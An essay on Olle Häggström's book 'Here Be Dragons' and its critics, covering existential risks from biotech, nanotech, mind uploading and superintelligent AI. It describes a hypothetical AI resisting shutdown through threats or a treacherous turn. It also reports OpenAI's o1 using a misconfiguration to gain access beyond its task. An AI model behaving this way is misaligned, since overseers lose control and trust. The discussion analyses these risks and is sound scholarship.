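# Olle Häggström's "Here Be Dragons": Science, Technology and Existential Risk

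## The book, its author and the technologies it surveys

*Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity* is a book by Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Oxford University Press published it in January 2016. Häggström argues that scientific and technical progress can harm humanity as well as help it, and could even cause its extinction, and that those who fund and carry out research should consider this when choosing what to pursue. Artificial intelligence takes up part of one of the book's ten chapters.

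Häggström took his doctorate at Chalmers in 1994 and worked in probability theory, notably on percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2004. He later wrote that proving obscure theorems had been fun, but that in mid-career it stopped being enough to motivate him. He wanted to work on the most crucial issues facing humanity, and the book was an early result of his attempt to identify them. He described the book as a smorgasbord of technologies, and in 2016 he had no settled view on which of them would matter most.

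Häggström summarised the book's thesis in *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies*, a post for his publisher's blog. He attacks the assumption, which he finds among the public, universities, funding agencies and ministries, that more progress is always better. He grants that science has improved life tremendously and admits to a romantic attachment to knowledge for its own sake, but he argues that people should reconsider any line of research whose benefits do not outweigh the global risks it creates. He considers halting progress altogether neither attractive nor realistic, and instead proposes to steer it by working out which technologies to pursue eagerly, which to approach with care and which perhaps to avoid. He describes present policy as "running blindfolded and at full speed into a minefield" because hardly anyone understands these questions well enough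 to steer.

A single technology whose dangers outweigh its benefits is enough to make "more is always better" false, so refuting one of Häggström's examples does not by itself refute his thesis.

The dragons of the title are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition excludes disasters that kill millions but leave the survivors able to recover, as well as several lesser harms that Häggström discusses, such as guns 3D-printed at home. The ten chapters are as follows.

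1. *Science for good and science for bad.* Häggström gives examples of dangerous knowledge and criticises funding bodies for ignoring what research may lead to.
2. *Our planet and its biosphere.* He explains climate science and then examines geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate.
3. *Engineering better humans?* The subjects are genetic selection, longer lives, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and uploading, also known as whole-brain emulation: running a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain.
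4. *Computer revolution.* After hardware and unemployment comes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to solve problems across many domains at about human level or above. Häggström asks whether machines that improve the design of machines could set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence, an intelligence explosion, and so produce superintelligence: a machine that far exceeds humans across the whole range of relevant abilities.
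5. *Going nano.* This chapter is about 3D printing and manufacturing with atomic precision.
6. *What is science?* Häggström discusses scientific method and statistics, including Bayesian reasoning, which means assigning probabilities to hypotheses and updating them as evidence arrives.
7. *The fallacious Doomsday Argument.* He rejects a purely statistical argument that humanity's end is probably near.
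8. *Doomsday nevertheless?* He turns to concrete ways in which the end might come.
9. *Space colonization and the Fermi Paradox.* Why do we see no sign of other civilisations, and should we try to attract their attention?
10. *What do we want and what should we do?* The last chapter is on ethics and policy, including discounting, the practice of giving a benefit or harm less weight the further in the future it lies.

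### From the climate to extraterrestrials

Emil Karlsson, a hostile reader who had already quarrelled with Häggström over significance tests, went through the book chapter by chapter and checked many of its facts in Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016). Some of his findings are minor. For example, medieval mapmakers did not habitually write "here be dragons" on unknown regions; he can trace the phrase to only two globes, both from around 1500. Other findings matter more and are best considered one technology at a time.

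The main geoengineering scheme in chapter 2 is to cool the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. It is cheap, but someone would have to keep spraying for decades or centuries, and temperatures would shoot up if a later generation stopped. Even during the spraying, the oceans would keep acidifying, regional climates might still change and the ozone layer might be damaged. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute whose own papers the book discusses, notes in his review that the method may tempt some nations and that one nation could use it alone. Häggström is sceptical of the scheme, and Karlsson calls these pages Häggström at his best.

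Karlsson is much more critical of some stranger proposals in the same chapter. Häggström describes a plan to make people intolerant of meat by turning their immune systems against bovine proteins, and another to make people smaller so that they eat less and need smaller cars. Karlsson objects that cattle and humans are close relatives, so an immune reaction to bovine proteins could spread to the body's own, and that height depends on too many genes for easy selection. These are good reasons not to pursue the proposals, but Häggström had said that he was not advocating them. Karlsson later conceded under his own post that he may have been a bit uncharitable about that disclaimer. Häggström's book also warns about this kind of remedy, one with harmful side effects that its inventors overlooked.

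The disagreement over engineered pathogens is more serious. Häggström opens the book with a story by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which physicists conceal the true value of a physical constant because anyone who knew it could blow up the sun. His real examples are the published sequence of the 1918 pandemic influenza strain and research on the changes that let influenza spread between mammals. Such work helps in developing vaccines but may also help terrorists. In the blog post, Häggström ranks keeping potent biological weapons out of terrorists' hands among the greatest challenges of the coming decades. According to Karlsson, he suggests that it would be better to suppress such research.

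Karlsson argues on Debunking Denialism that secrecy would backfire. It would cut off the international collaboration on which vaccines depend, it would probably fail (he cites Edward Snowden's leaks), and a leak would look to other countries like a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. He adds that the dangerous knowledge is already available. He roughly estimates that more than a million researchers know enough to make a biological weapon. If one per cent of them are psychopaths, that gives 10,000 dangerous people, yet attacks have been very rare.

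The case against secrecy is strong, and it weakens Häggström's remedy. The estimate, however, supports his concern. If 10,000 dangerous people already have the means to do harm, safety depends on their not wanting to, and a few quiet decades are weak evidence of what will happen when the tools become cheaper and the agents deadlier. Karlsson offers the remark that apparent dragons live all around us as reassurance, but it provides little.

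Chapter 3, on human enhancement, describes the largest potential gains. Häggström reports a calculation by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that selecting one embryo from a thousand by its genes would raise IQ by about 24 points. If technicians could derive sperm and eggs directly from the chosen embryos, without waiting for anyone to grow up, ten rounds of selection with ten embryos each would add about 130 points. Häggström concedes that IQ has no established meaning at that level and that inbreeding would be a problem. He does not share the worry that being designed robs a person of dignity, because he sees no reason to mind it more than having come about by chance. He worries about an arms race in which people and nations adopt each enhancement because they fear falling behind. He neither fully supports nor fully opposes enhancement.

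Karlsson makes several good points. Häggström claims that doctors increasingly diagnose mere shyness as social anxiety disorder, and he supports this with one book review. Debunking Denialism cites a survey of American adolescents in which only a fraction of the shy had the disorder, and those who had it were markedly more impaired. On embryo selection, the figure of 130 is doubtful because, as Karlsson points out, the genetic effects researchers can add up fall short of the heritability found in twin studies, and most genes influence several traits, so selecting for one may damage another.

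Karlsson's argument about ageing is weaker. Häggström notes that life expectancy in the leading countries has grown by about three months a year for 150 years. Karlsson replies that the gain came mostly from more children surviving, but the passage he quotes in support also reports that death rates among the old fell in the twentieth century, with continuing improvement past the age of eighty. He also argues from thermodynamics that ageing is physically inevitable, but overlooks that a living body takes in energy and uses it for repair. If the critics are right on every point, enhancement will be slower and weaker than Häggström imagines, and both its promise and its danger will be smaller.

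Of the technologies the book surveys, nanotechnology is the one whose physics is disputed. Atomically precise manufacturing, an idea developed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, would assemble products with every atom in its intended place and could make a vast range of goods cheaply. It carries two dangers: "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines multiply out of control and destroy all life, and the uncontrolled spread of cheap weapons. In a review headed *Here Be Dragons*, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) includes only the second in his list of the hazards Häggström raises.

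Karlsson thinks the whole technology is probably impossible. He argues that twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a machine placing a billion a second would take 19 million years to place them all. He also objects that the machine's "fingers" would be far bigger than an atom and would stick to it. Häggström accepts the first objection for a single machine and answers the second by pointing to ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. Karlsson replies on Debunking Denialism that ribosomes join ready-made molecules, work only in water and make only proteins, and that perhaps 30 per cent of what they make is defective.

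A reader familiar with Drexler's work agreed in the comments that ribosomes prove little and that grey goo is unrealistic; Drexler himself had given up self-replicating nanobots long before. But the reader also showed that the figure of 19 million years assumes a single machine, which nobody proposes. If each assembly site places a million atoms a second, a kilogram of carbon an hour takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ sites, and at 32 nanometres a side they would fill roughly half a cubic centimetre. (The reader's own figures are ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, fairly state that atomically precise manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible, but that if it is, the effects on society could be dramatic. Häggström should drop grey goo, but this is nearly enough for his purpose, since he is asking for foresight about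 technologies that may arrive.

The last hazard is sending messages to possible extraterrestrials, which some scientists want to do in the hope of contact and perhaps of learning something. Häggström calls this "inexcusably reckless", because a civilisation far ahead of ours might destroy us for our raw materials or to stop us from becoming a threat. He concludes that we should not send such messages, and according to Bergström he adds that we should perhaps give up radar astronomy too. Karlsson writes "radio astronomy", which makes the suggestion sound sillier than it is, because radar astronomers transmit signals while radio astronomers only listen for them.

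The main objection on Debunking Denialism is that Earth has been leaking television and radio signals for years, so a deliberate message adds hardly any risk. Häggström had anticipated this, arguing that there is little point in sending a message if it makes us no easier to notice. Karlsson says that this confuses risk with benefit, because a sender can choose a message's content and direction. But aiming a signal makes it more likely that somebody receives it, which raises both the benefit and the risk, though nobody knows how large that risk is.

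### Uploading and the exchange with Robin Hanson

Mind uploading is hypothetical, and Häggström mainly considers a destructive version, which would involve cutting a preserved brain into thin slices, scanning them and running the resulting model on a computer. He addresses two philosophical questions before any forecast.

Häggström leans towards the computational theory of mind, on which the copy would be conscious if it carried out the right computation, whatever it was made of. If he discovered that a good friend had a computer in place of a brain, he would probably go on believing that the friend had experiences. Bergström suspects that he himself would instead decide he had been wrong about the friend, and adds, sensibly, that neither reaction proves much.

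To examine whether a copy of a person would be the same person, Häggström imagines a teleporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds a replica in New York. He distinguishes two senses of surviving until Thursday. A person survives in the weak sense if someone on Thursday has their personality and memories, allowing for normal changes. The strong sense also requires whatever makes that someone the same person and not merely a copy. Häggström finds no plausible candidate for this extra requirement. The obvious one is that the body follows an unbroken path through space and time, but he sees no reason why that should matter, so he drops the strong sense by Occam's razor. It follows that one person could survive in two bodies at once.

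Bergström replies with Leibniz's principle that identical things share all their properties, so a copy in Gothenburg and a copy in New York are not identical. Karlsson argues similarly on Debunking Denialism that two shirts of the same make are alike but are still two shirts. This seems right as an objection to strict identity. It does not rule out the weaker view that a successor with my memories and character would give me everything I care about in survival, and someone deciding whether to upload could act on that view.

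For the social consequences Häggström turned to Robin Hanson, an American economist who had been working on them for two decades. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumes that engineers learn to copy brains before they learn to design human-level intelligence from scratch. An upload is then software that does human work, and its owner can copy it. Take a contract lawyer who has uploaded and is wondering whether to make a copy of herself. She has some minimum income *m* below which she thinks the copy's life would not be worth living. The copy needs a new brain and body, which it can buy on credit. So if *w* is the wage and *r* the cost of servicing the loan, she is willing to copy as long as

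*w* > *m* + *r*.

Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage *w* down. Even if most uploads refuse to take part, a few willing ones can fill the market. Wages fall to about the lowest level that any capable upload will accept, and copies of that one upload come to make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

Selection then favors uploads whose values let them accept hard or short lives. They multiply, and the others become a shrinking minority. Hanson expected the survivors to see the end of a recent copy as not much worse than forgetting a drunken party. Total wealth would still rise, and ordinary people who owned enough capital could live on the returns.

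Häggström summarises the later versions of the forecast in a few paragraphs. By his account, it assumes that engineers copy brains by brute force, with little understanding of thought, and that hardware costs keep falling exponentially. The population of uploads grows to billions and then trillions, and wages sink until a shortage of energy, computing time and storage stops the growth, as hunger limits population in Malthus's theory. Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work; each runs for a few hours and then ends. On whether they would revolt, Häggström quotes Hanson's answer that "when life is cheap, death is cheap". He also reports Hanson's reply to the charge that the scenario is dystopian, which is that a huge population can contain a great deal of well-being even if each member has little, and that cheap stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre could keep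 the workers content. Häggström recommends treating the scenario with considerable scepticism.

Hanson soon replied in a blog post also titled *Here Be Dragons*, where he quoted the passages at length and corrected them. He wrote that his argument requires only that hardware costs at some point fall far enough to make uploads substantially cheaper than human workers, not that they keep falling. The upload population grows quickly mainly because factories can produce hardware worth as much as themselves within months. Spurs need not end, since they could retire to a much slower speed, and an upload about to split can ask itself whether it would do the job if it found itself to be the spur. Hanson did not think he had ever mentioned the pleasure centre. He had described uploads who live in spectacular virtual worlds, free of hunger, disease and intense pain, and who find fulfilment in demanding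 work at which they excel. He added that every theory about something not yet seen relies on assumptions that people can question, so this is no objection to his in particular.

On his Swedish blog, Häggström listed Hanson's post among the early reactions to the book and called the complaint "delvis berättigat" (partly justified), but he did not say which part. The pleasure-centre remark is the most obvious candidate, because it makes Hanson's contented workforce sound drugged. The correction about hardware also makes the forecast harder to dismiss, because a one-off fall in cost is easier to believe in than an endless one.

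Still, Hanson's corrections do not change the summary's gloomy main point. In 1994 he himself predicted that wages would fall dramatically, that selection would favour uploads who value life "even when life is hard or short", and that uploads would give up frills that did not add enough to their productivity to justify the expense. He also warned that pirates might steal copies and torture them into slave labour. Hanson disputes how such lives would feel, but economics cannot settle that. Caution is still warranted despite his defence of theorising, because a long chain of untested assumptions deserves less confidence than a short one, in economics as elsewhere.

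Häggström reached no verdict on whether to develop mind uploading. Five years later, he wrote in *Aspects of Mind Uploading* (2021) that the question "remains as unclear as ever".

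## The argument about superintelligent machines

The machines in chapter 4 of *Here Be Dragons* would have only the motives their makers gave them, on purpose or by accident, whereas an upload would keep a human being's motives. Häggström fears that the machines' motives could lead to human extinction. His argument has six steps.

1. Intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization" (p. 104), the ability to reach goals effectively in many different fields. Consciousness does not come into it. Häggström (2023), in *Are large language models intelligent?*, still keeps the two apart: intelligence is what someone can do, and consciousness is what it feels like to be them.
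2. Human intelligence is not the highest possible (p. 101).
3. Engineers may well build AGI this century (pp. 101 and 106–107).
4. Machines may then improve the design of machines, and each improvement may speed up the next (p. 108).
5. The resulting superintelligence would keep whatever final goal it started with and adopt instrumental goals that help it get there (pp. 114–116).
6. If the final goal fits badly with human welfare, people may lose control, and perhaps their lives.

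Häggström took much of this argument from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose case he found inconclusive but strong enough to take very seriously. Since Häggström claims only that there is a risk, nobody can refute him just by describing a future in which things go well. But the steps of the argument depend on one another, so doubt about any of them lowers the probability of catastrophe. On page 126 he complains that sceptics have produced few good counterarguments and asks them to write theirs down carefully.

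### From computers to an intelligence explosion

Häggström calls the belief that nothing could be smarter than a human "anthropo-hubristic and insane". Karlsson, writing on Debunking Denialism, agrees but replies that nothing shows computers can become smarter than people either. His reply matters less than it seems to, because a program that only equalled a good researcher but ran a thousand times faster would do almost three years' thinking in a day. Whether anyone can write such a program is a harder question.

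The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt doubted that people could build superintelligent machines. He imagined a "Library of Turing" containing every possible computer program up to some enormous length. He accepted that some of these programs are far more intelligent than people, but they make up such a tiny fraction of the library that an exhaustive search would never find one. Evolution produced the human brain through small improvements, but he thought that nobody knew how to follow such a path and that machine learning was unlikely to be one. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, replied that the library must have structure, because otherwise nobody could write useful programs. Engineers can imitate evolution and can also use their own intelligence to take bigger steps. Machine learning has since produced far more capable systems than Husfeldt expected, so Häggström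 now has the stronger case.

Häggström's evidence on timing is weaker. He relies on surveys of experts and on the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that programmers could breed intelligent programs by artificial selection. Karlsson objects that people have wrongly predicted human-level AI for about sixty years, and that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. He adds that plant breeders succeed because they select for a few visible traits in genomes that tolerate change, whereas source code may tolerate very little. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust new ones, but they do not show that human-level AI will never come. Häggström also treats experts selectively. According to Bergström, he concedes that most of them consider an intelligence explosion unrealistic (p. 123). Häggström later replied that most of these people had never thought seriously about the question.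 That may be true, but it would also be a reason to discount many of the answers in a survey.

For the explosion itself, Häggström uses a toy model that he credits to Yudkowsky. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, roughly every year and a half. Suppose that human researchers need *T* years to double the speed of computers, and that machines running on those computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes *T* years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes *T*/2, the one after that *T*/4, and so on. The time needed for all the doublings together is

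*T*(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 2*T*.

If *T* is a year and a half, speed would grow without limit within three years. Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, but ten doublings would already make the machines about a thousand times faster.

The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. To illustrate how much depends on this, let each doubling need *c* times the work of the last. The doublings then take *T*, *T*(*c*/2), *T*(*c*/2)² and so on, and the total is

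2*T*/(2 − *c*), provided that *c* is less than 2.

If *c* is 1.5, the explosion takes 4*T*, and if *c* is 1.9, it takes 20*T*. If *c* is exactly 2, the problems get harder as fast as the researchers get quicker, so speed still doubles every *T* years. Above 2, progress slows down. Progress also depends on delays that faster thinking cannot shorten. If every doubling requires a new factory that takes a year to build, ten doublings take at least ten years. Karlsson's remark that ever smaller transistors may cost ever more is a reason to expect *c* to exceed 1. Nobody knows whether it exceeds 2, and we cannot learn this from the model.

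Karlsson also accuses Häggström of contradicting himself. On page 97 Häggström calls Moore's law and similar trends "no more than nice pieces of curve-fitting", but on page 152 the law is his first piece of empirical evidence when he defends such forecasts as science. Karlsson adds that chip companies used the law as a target, which made it partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The contradiction is smaller than Karlsson thinks, because a curve fitted to past data is still evidence about the past, and Häggström says on page 97 that growth may fall below the curve at any time. But the evidence is about hardware, and what a machine can do depends on more than its number of parts. Karlsson notes that a roundworm finds food and reproduces with only 302 neurons. Häggström agrees that hardware is not enough, so Moore's law is little help in predicting when machines will become intelligent.

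He later loosened the third step. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, Häggström (2021) suggests that machines may start improving themselves before they match people at everything. He mentions a program that was better than any human at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. The program apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner stays there, which every human player soon notices. If a machine can excel at Sokoban without common sense, he sees no clear reason why it could not do so at something bigger, such as seizing power. The example shows only that this is possible, since a puzzle is far simpler than the world, but it is a reason not to treat every silly mistake by a machine as proof that danger is remote.

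### The paperclip machine

Häggström's account of machine motives comes from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents will adopt much the same instrumental goals whatever their final goals are. These instrumental goals are to survive, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their final goals unchanged.

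Bostrom's best-known example combines the two theses. A factory owner gives a machine the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The machine improves itself until it is superintelligent, then turns the Earth, the solar system and perhaps most of the observable universe into paperclips. It kills people as a precaution, because it foresees that they will try to stop it, and not out of hatred (p. 116). In a footnote, Häggström admits that it would be silly to start an intelligence explosion with such a goal on purpose, but says it might happen by mistake if many teams were building fairly intelligent machines for everyday jobs and one machine turned out just good enough to begin improving itself.

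Tobias Malm, a reader of Häggström's blog, asked why a superintelligent machine would take its order so literally. People understand that someone who asks whether they can open the window wants it open, he argued, so a machine clever enough to conquer the world should understand that the paperclip factory's owner only wants to earn a living. Häggström answered that the machine gets its goal before it becomes superintelligent. Later it may understand perfectly well what the owner meant, but its goal will still be to make paperclips. This reply is less convincing for today's language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean before anyone gives them a task, although a model can still understand a wish without having the goal of fulfilling it.

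### Can a machine want anything?

The philosopher John Searle thought this scenario was confused. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for replying in Chinese to notes written in Chinese. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that a computer following its program understands nothing either. In 2014 he added that superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy us, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations".

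Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts Searle's Chinese room for the sake of argument and shows that it still would not rule out an uprising. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer would contain structures that function as desires, whether or not it felt anything, and Häggström calls these "z-desires", with z for zombie. Chess programs already have them. A program that adjusts itself by playing many fast games may come to favour positions with both rooks on the c-file, and will then move its rooks there although no programmer told it to. Knowing that this is only a z-desire does not help its opponent, and a machine with a z-desire to wipe out humanity would be no safer than one with a real desire to do so.

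Karlsson replies on Debunking Denialism that desires may not exist, like the "impetus" of Aristotelian physics, in which case calling them z-desires does not help. But the rooks still go to the c-file, whatever we call the cause. Häggström made a similar point in reply to Malm, who had objected to his remark that a thermostat "prefers" twenty degrees. In his view, an agent's goals are nothing beyond its physical make-up, and we speak of goals when that helps us understand its behaviour. Speaking of goals hardly helps with a rolling stone, helps a little with a thermostat and is indispensable with a politician. This account of goals is enough for his argument, which is about what the machine does.

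Häggström and Bergström also disagreed for years about the Chinese room. Häggström suggested that if Searle memorised the whole rulebook, Searle's body would house two minds, one of which knows Chinese (p. 71). Bergström answered that he himself could "play" grandmaster chess if a grandmaster sat next to him and told him the moves, but nobody would say that he had acquired a second self. He says that whoever wrote the program is the one who really knows Chinese. This fits badly with chess, where programs beat the people who wrote them.

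In 2022 Häggström conceded that he had sometimes overstated his side. He has no firm view on whether the second mind would be conscious, and suspects that the question is meaningless because nobody could memorise the rulebook. He needs only to show that it could be conscious, since Searle claims to have ruled that out. Bergström had objected that a mind that knows only Chinese could not use a rulebook written in English. Häggström replied that he himself understands Swedish because of the firing thresholds of neurons he knows nothing about. His argument defeats Searle's proof without showing that any computer is conscious, and it matters more for mind uploading than for the danger from superintelligent machines. Bergström himself says he cannot rule out robots running amok, intelligent or not, but adds that dangerous machines are nothing new.

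Bergström also doubts that programs can invent anything. The book quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's definition of intelligence, which involves using "novel means" to reach a goal. Bergström thinks that a program's abilities are fixed once it is written, because even its learning follows the original instructions. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could choose a move that nobody had ever played, but he doubts that it could have thought of poisoning Kasparov's coffee.

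Häggström's answer comes from Alan Turing. Ada Lovelace, who worked on early computer designs in the nineteenth century, had said that the credit for anything a machine creates belongs to its programmer. Turing pointed out that by the same reasoning the credit for a person's ideas belongs to their genes and upbringing, and proposed to call someone creative if they produce something nobody had anticipated. AI systems have since passed that test in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes many short programs and an automatic checker keeps the best ones to improve further. The system was applied to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a certain grid one can choose with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, one of its programs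 found 512 such points, where the previous record was 496. Programs can therefore find new means to a given end, which is all the creativity the paperclip machine needs. This result does not show that they would invent new ends.

### Would it keep its goal?

Karlsson doubts that there are final goals at all. When people ask why they have a goal that seems final, it may turn out to be an instrumental one. People question their goals and sometimes change them radically, and he sees no reason why a smarter machine couldn't do the same. He imagines an AGI that guards nuclear missiles, realises they are a dumb idea and shoots them all into space.

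The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful version of this objection in 2021. They argue that a superintelligence would exceed people in practically every field, including ethics, so it should work out that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine needs some standard by which to compare two goals. While it is considering a change, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the old one. The same applies to Karlsson's guard. Missiles are a dumb idea by our standards, but a machine whose only final goal is to guard them has no reason to apply those standards.

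The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a machine could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

Häggström also says that for Müller and Cannon to be right, there would have to be an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and, once it knew it, would be compelled to act on. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule this out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they did hold, people might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn us into something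 that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Karlsson's remaining objections are easier to answer. He argues that not every goal is compatible with every level of intelligence, since a bacterium cannot have the goal of learning poetry. But the thesis allows for exceptions with the word "almost", and the danger comes from highly intelligent agents. He also argues that a machine devoted to its goal would never spend resources on improving itself, but a factory owner who wants to sell as many paperclips as possible still buys better machinery.

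Häggström himself raised harder doubts in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), which examines four. One concerns goals that refer to the agent's own mind, where Bostrom had already noted the awkward case of a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid. Another comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that building a machine to safeguard human values may be even harder than it appears, because physically everything is just an arrangement of particles. The other two concern objective morality and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström judged all four "far from conclusive" but concluded that predictions from the theory call for caution. In an interview with Philosophical Disquisitions, *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), he also discussed problems with the distinction between final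 and instrumental goals, which Karlsson had attacked three years earlier.

The messiness of human motivation seems the most serious of these. The argument about comparing goals works well for an agent that maximises one fixed quantity. People, the only highly intelligent agents we knew of when Häggström wrote the book, do not seem to do this, and it is unclear why machines that learn from examples would.

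A fixed goal may also be a disadvantage when a machine has to deal with others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip machine whose programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep its word once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give real weight to their wishes, because a modified machine that survives will make more paperclips than one that is switched off. For this to work, the machine must care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of its goal. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal, but each of many equal rivals might give up nearly all of its original goal to survive.

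Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while in the weak version each such pair is possible in some environment. They reject only the strong version. They end their abstract, which Häggström (2020) reproduces in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, by claiming that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI. This seems too strong. In their own story, the machine changes its goal while it is weak, so when it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer aims to do so. If people could inspect a machine's goals while it was still weak, the risk would be smaller.

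### Control and limited tasks

According to Bergström, the book argues that a superintelligence could stop people from switching it off by threatening terrible punishments (pp. 114–115). Bergström is not persuaded, because the machine could not carry out its threats once it was off, and a guard can keep a much cleverer prisoner locked up. He is right about a machine that exists in one place and has no helpers. Häggström has a better answer in what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn: a machine with unfriendly goals would behave well until it was too strong to stop, so nobody would try to switch it off in time.

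But the philosopher John Danaher compared this answer with the religious view that apparently pointless suffering may serve a purpose too deep for us to see. If friendly and treacherous machines would both behave well, then good behaviour is very weak evidence of friendliness, and a treacherous machine might already exist. Häggström called the parallel highly worrying and did not know what to make of it. It does not rule out the treacherous turn, but it does mean that watching what machines do will never be enough to settle whether they are friendly, and that people need some way of examining the machines' goals directly.

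Karlsson's last objection is that no reasonable programmer would let a machine optimise for ever. A real paperclip machine would have a daily quota and a limited supply of wire, and would not need superintelligence. Pinker gave much the same advice at a meeting in Brussels in 2017: "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström replied that giving a machine goals that fit ours well enough to avoid catastrophe is difficult and easy to get wrong. Limits do help, because a machine with a goal of only a thousand paperclips a day has no reason to convert the galaxy. But it may still have a reason to stop anyone from interfering with its quota, and whoever sets the limits has to think of everything the machine must not do along the way.

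*OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a small example from a security test. The company's AI model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a faulty set-up gave it access to the software controlling the test environment. It used this access to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the hidden text. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but noted that when the model could not reach its goal as intended, it gained more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. So a machine given a limited task may still go beyond what its makers intended, and it can do so without malice, as Häggström argued. This one harmless episode is not evidence of a permanent final goal or a treacherous turn, and it does not show whether a machine could permanently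 escape human control.

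## Unprecedented risks, future people and research policy

The later chapters of *Here Be Dragons* discuss how to reason about unprecedented events such as an intelligence explosion or human extinction, how much such events matter and what to do about them.

### Can forecasts be scientific?

At Häggström's invitation, David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, wrote a post for Häggström's blog titled *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013). In it, he imagines a Mesopotamian who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time, 5,000 years ago. The man predicts horseless chariots, tracks across the planet and flying machines that drop city-destroying bombs. His neighbours tell him to calm down and get the harvest in, perhaps with a four-wheeled wagon. Sumpter sides with the neighbours even though the predictions came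 true, because one passing chariot is much better evidence for wagons than for bombers. Scientists test their models against data and revise them, and he saw no data that could be used to test predictions of an intelligence explosion.

Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*, which lists some relevant data: the growth of computing power, the fact that nature has produced intelligence at least once, and research on human biases. Nobody can yet test a prediction about machines in 2100, but the same is true of climate scientists' long-range predictions, which they derive from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He also notes that nobody has checked whether a newborn baby would survive half an hour in fuming nitric acid, yet chemistry and physiology leave no doubt that it would not.

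Häggström also took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion must be very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than, say, a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind. He used the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had finished in all 16 attempts, as a counterexample. The whole race is 42 times as long as its first 500 metres, but he put his chance of finishing at 0.97, only slightly below the 0.995 he gave for reaching 500 metres.

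Sumpter answered in the comments that he had never called the explosion unlikely. He could predict Häggström's race because he had a model that worked for many other runners. For machine intelligence, he could invent any number of plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, and had no way to choose between them. Häggström suggested in the end that they disagreed about how much deduction a science may contain relative to its data, and that he would allow more when the future of humanity might be at stake.

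Häggström is right that a claim can be scientific before anyone can test it directly. But in his comparison with climate science, climate scientists have measured the links in their chain of reasoning, whereas nobody in 2013 had measured the crucial link for an intelligence explosion, namely how quickly improvements get harder to find. Sumpter's story is also flawed, because wagons and bombers are not rival hypotheses, so the high probability of wagons is no reason to ignore bombers.

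Häggström (2017) later objected to treating either side's view as the default. He imagined an opponent who assumes that superintelligence is within reach until somebody proves there is an obstacle, and called this just as arbitrary as assuming the opposite. The data have since improved. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that forecasters can now compare working AI systems with people, whereas they once had to rely on hardware trends and estimates of the brain's computing power.

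### Probabilities for things that have never happened

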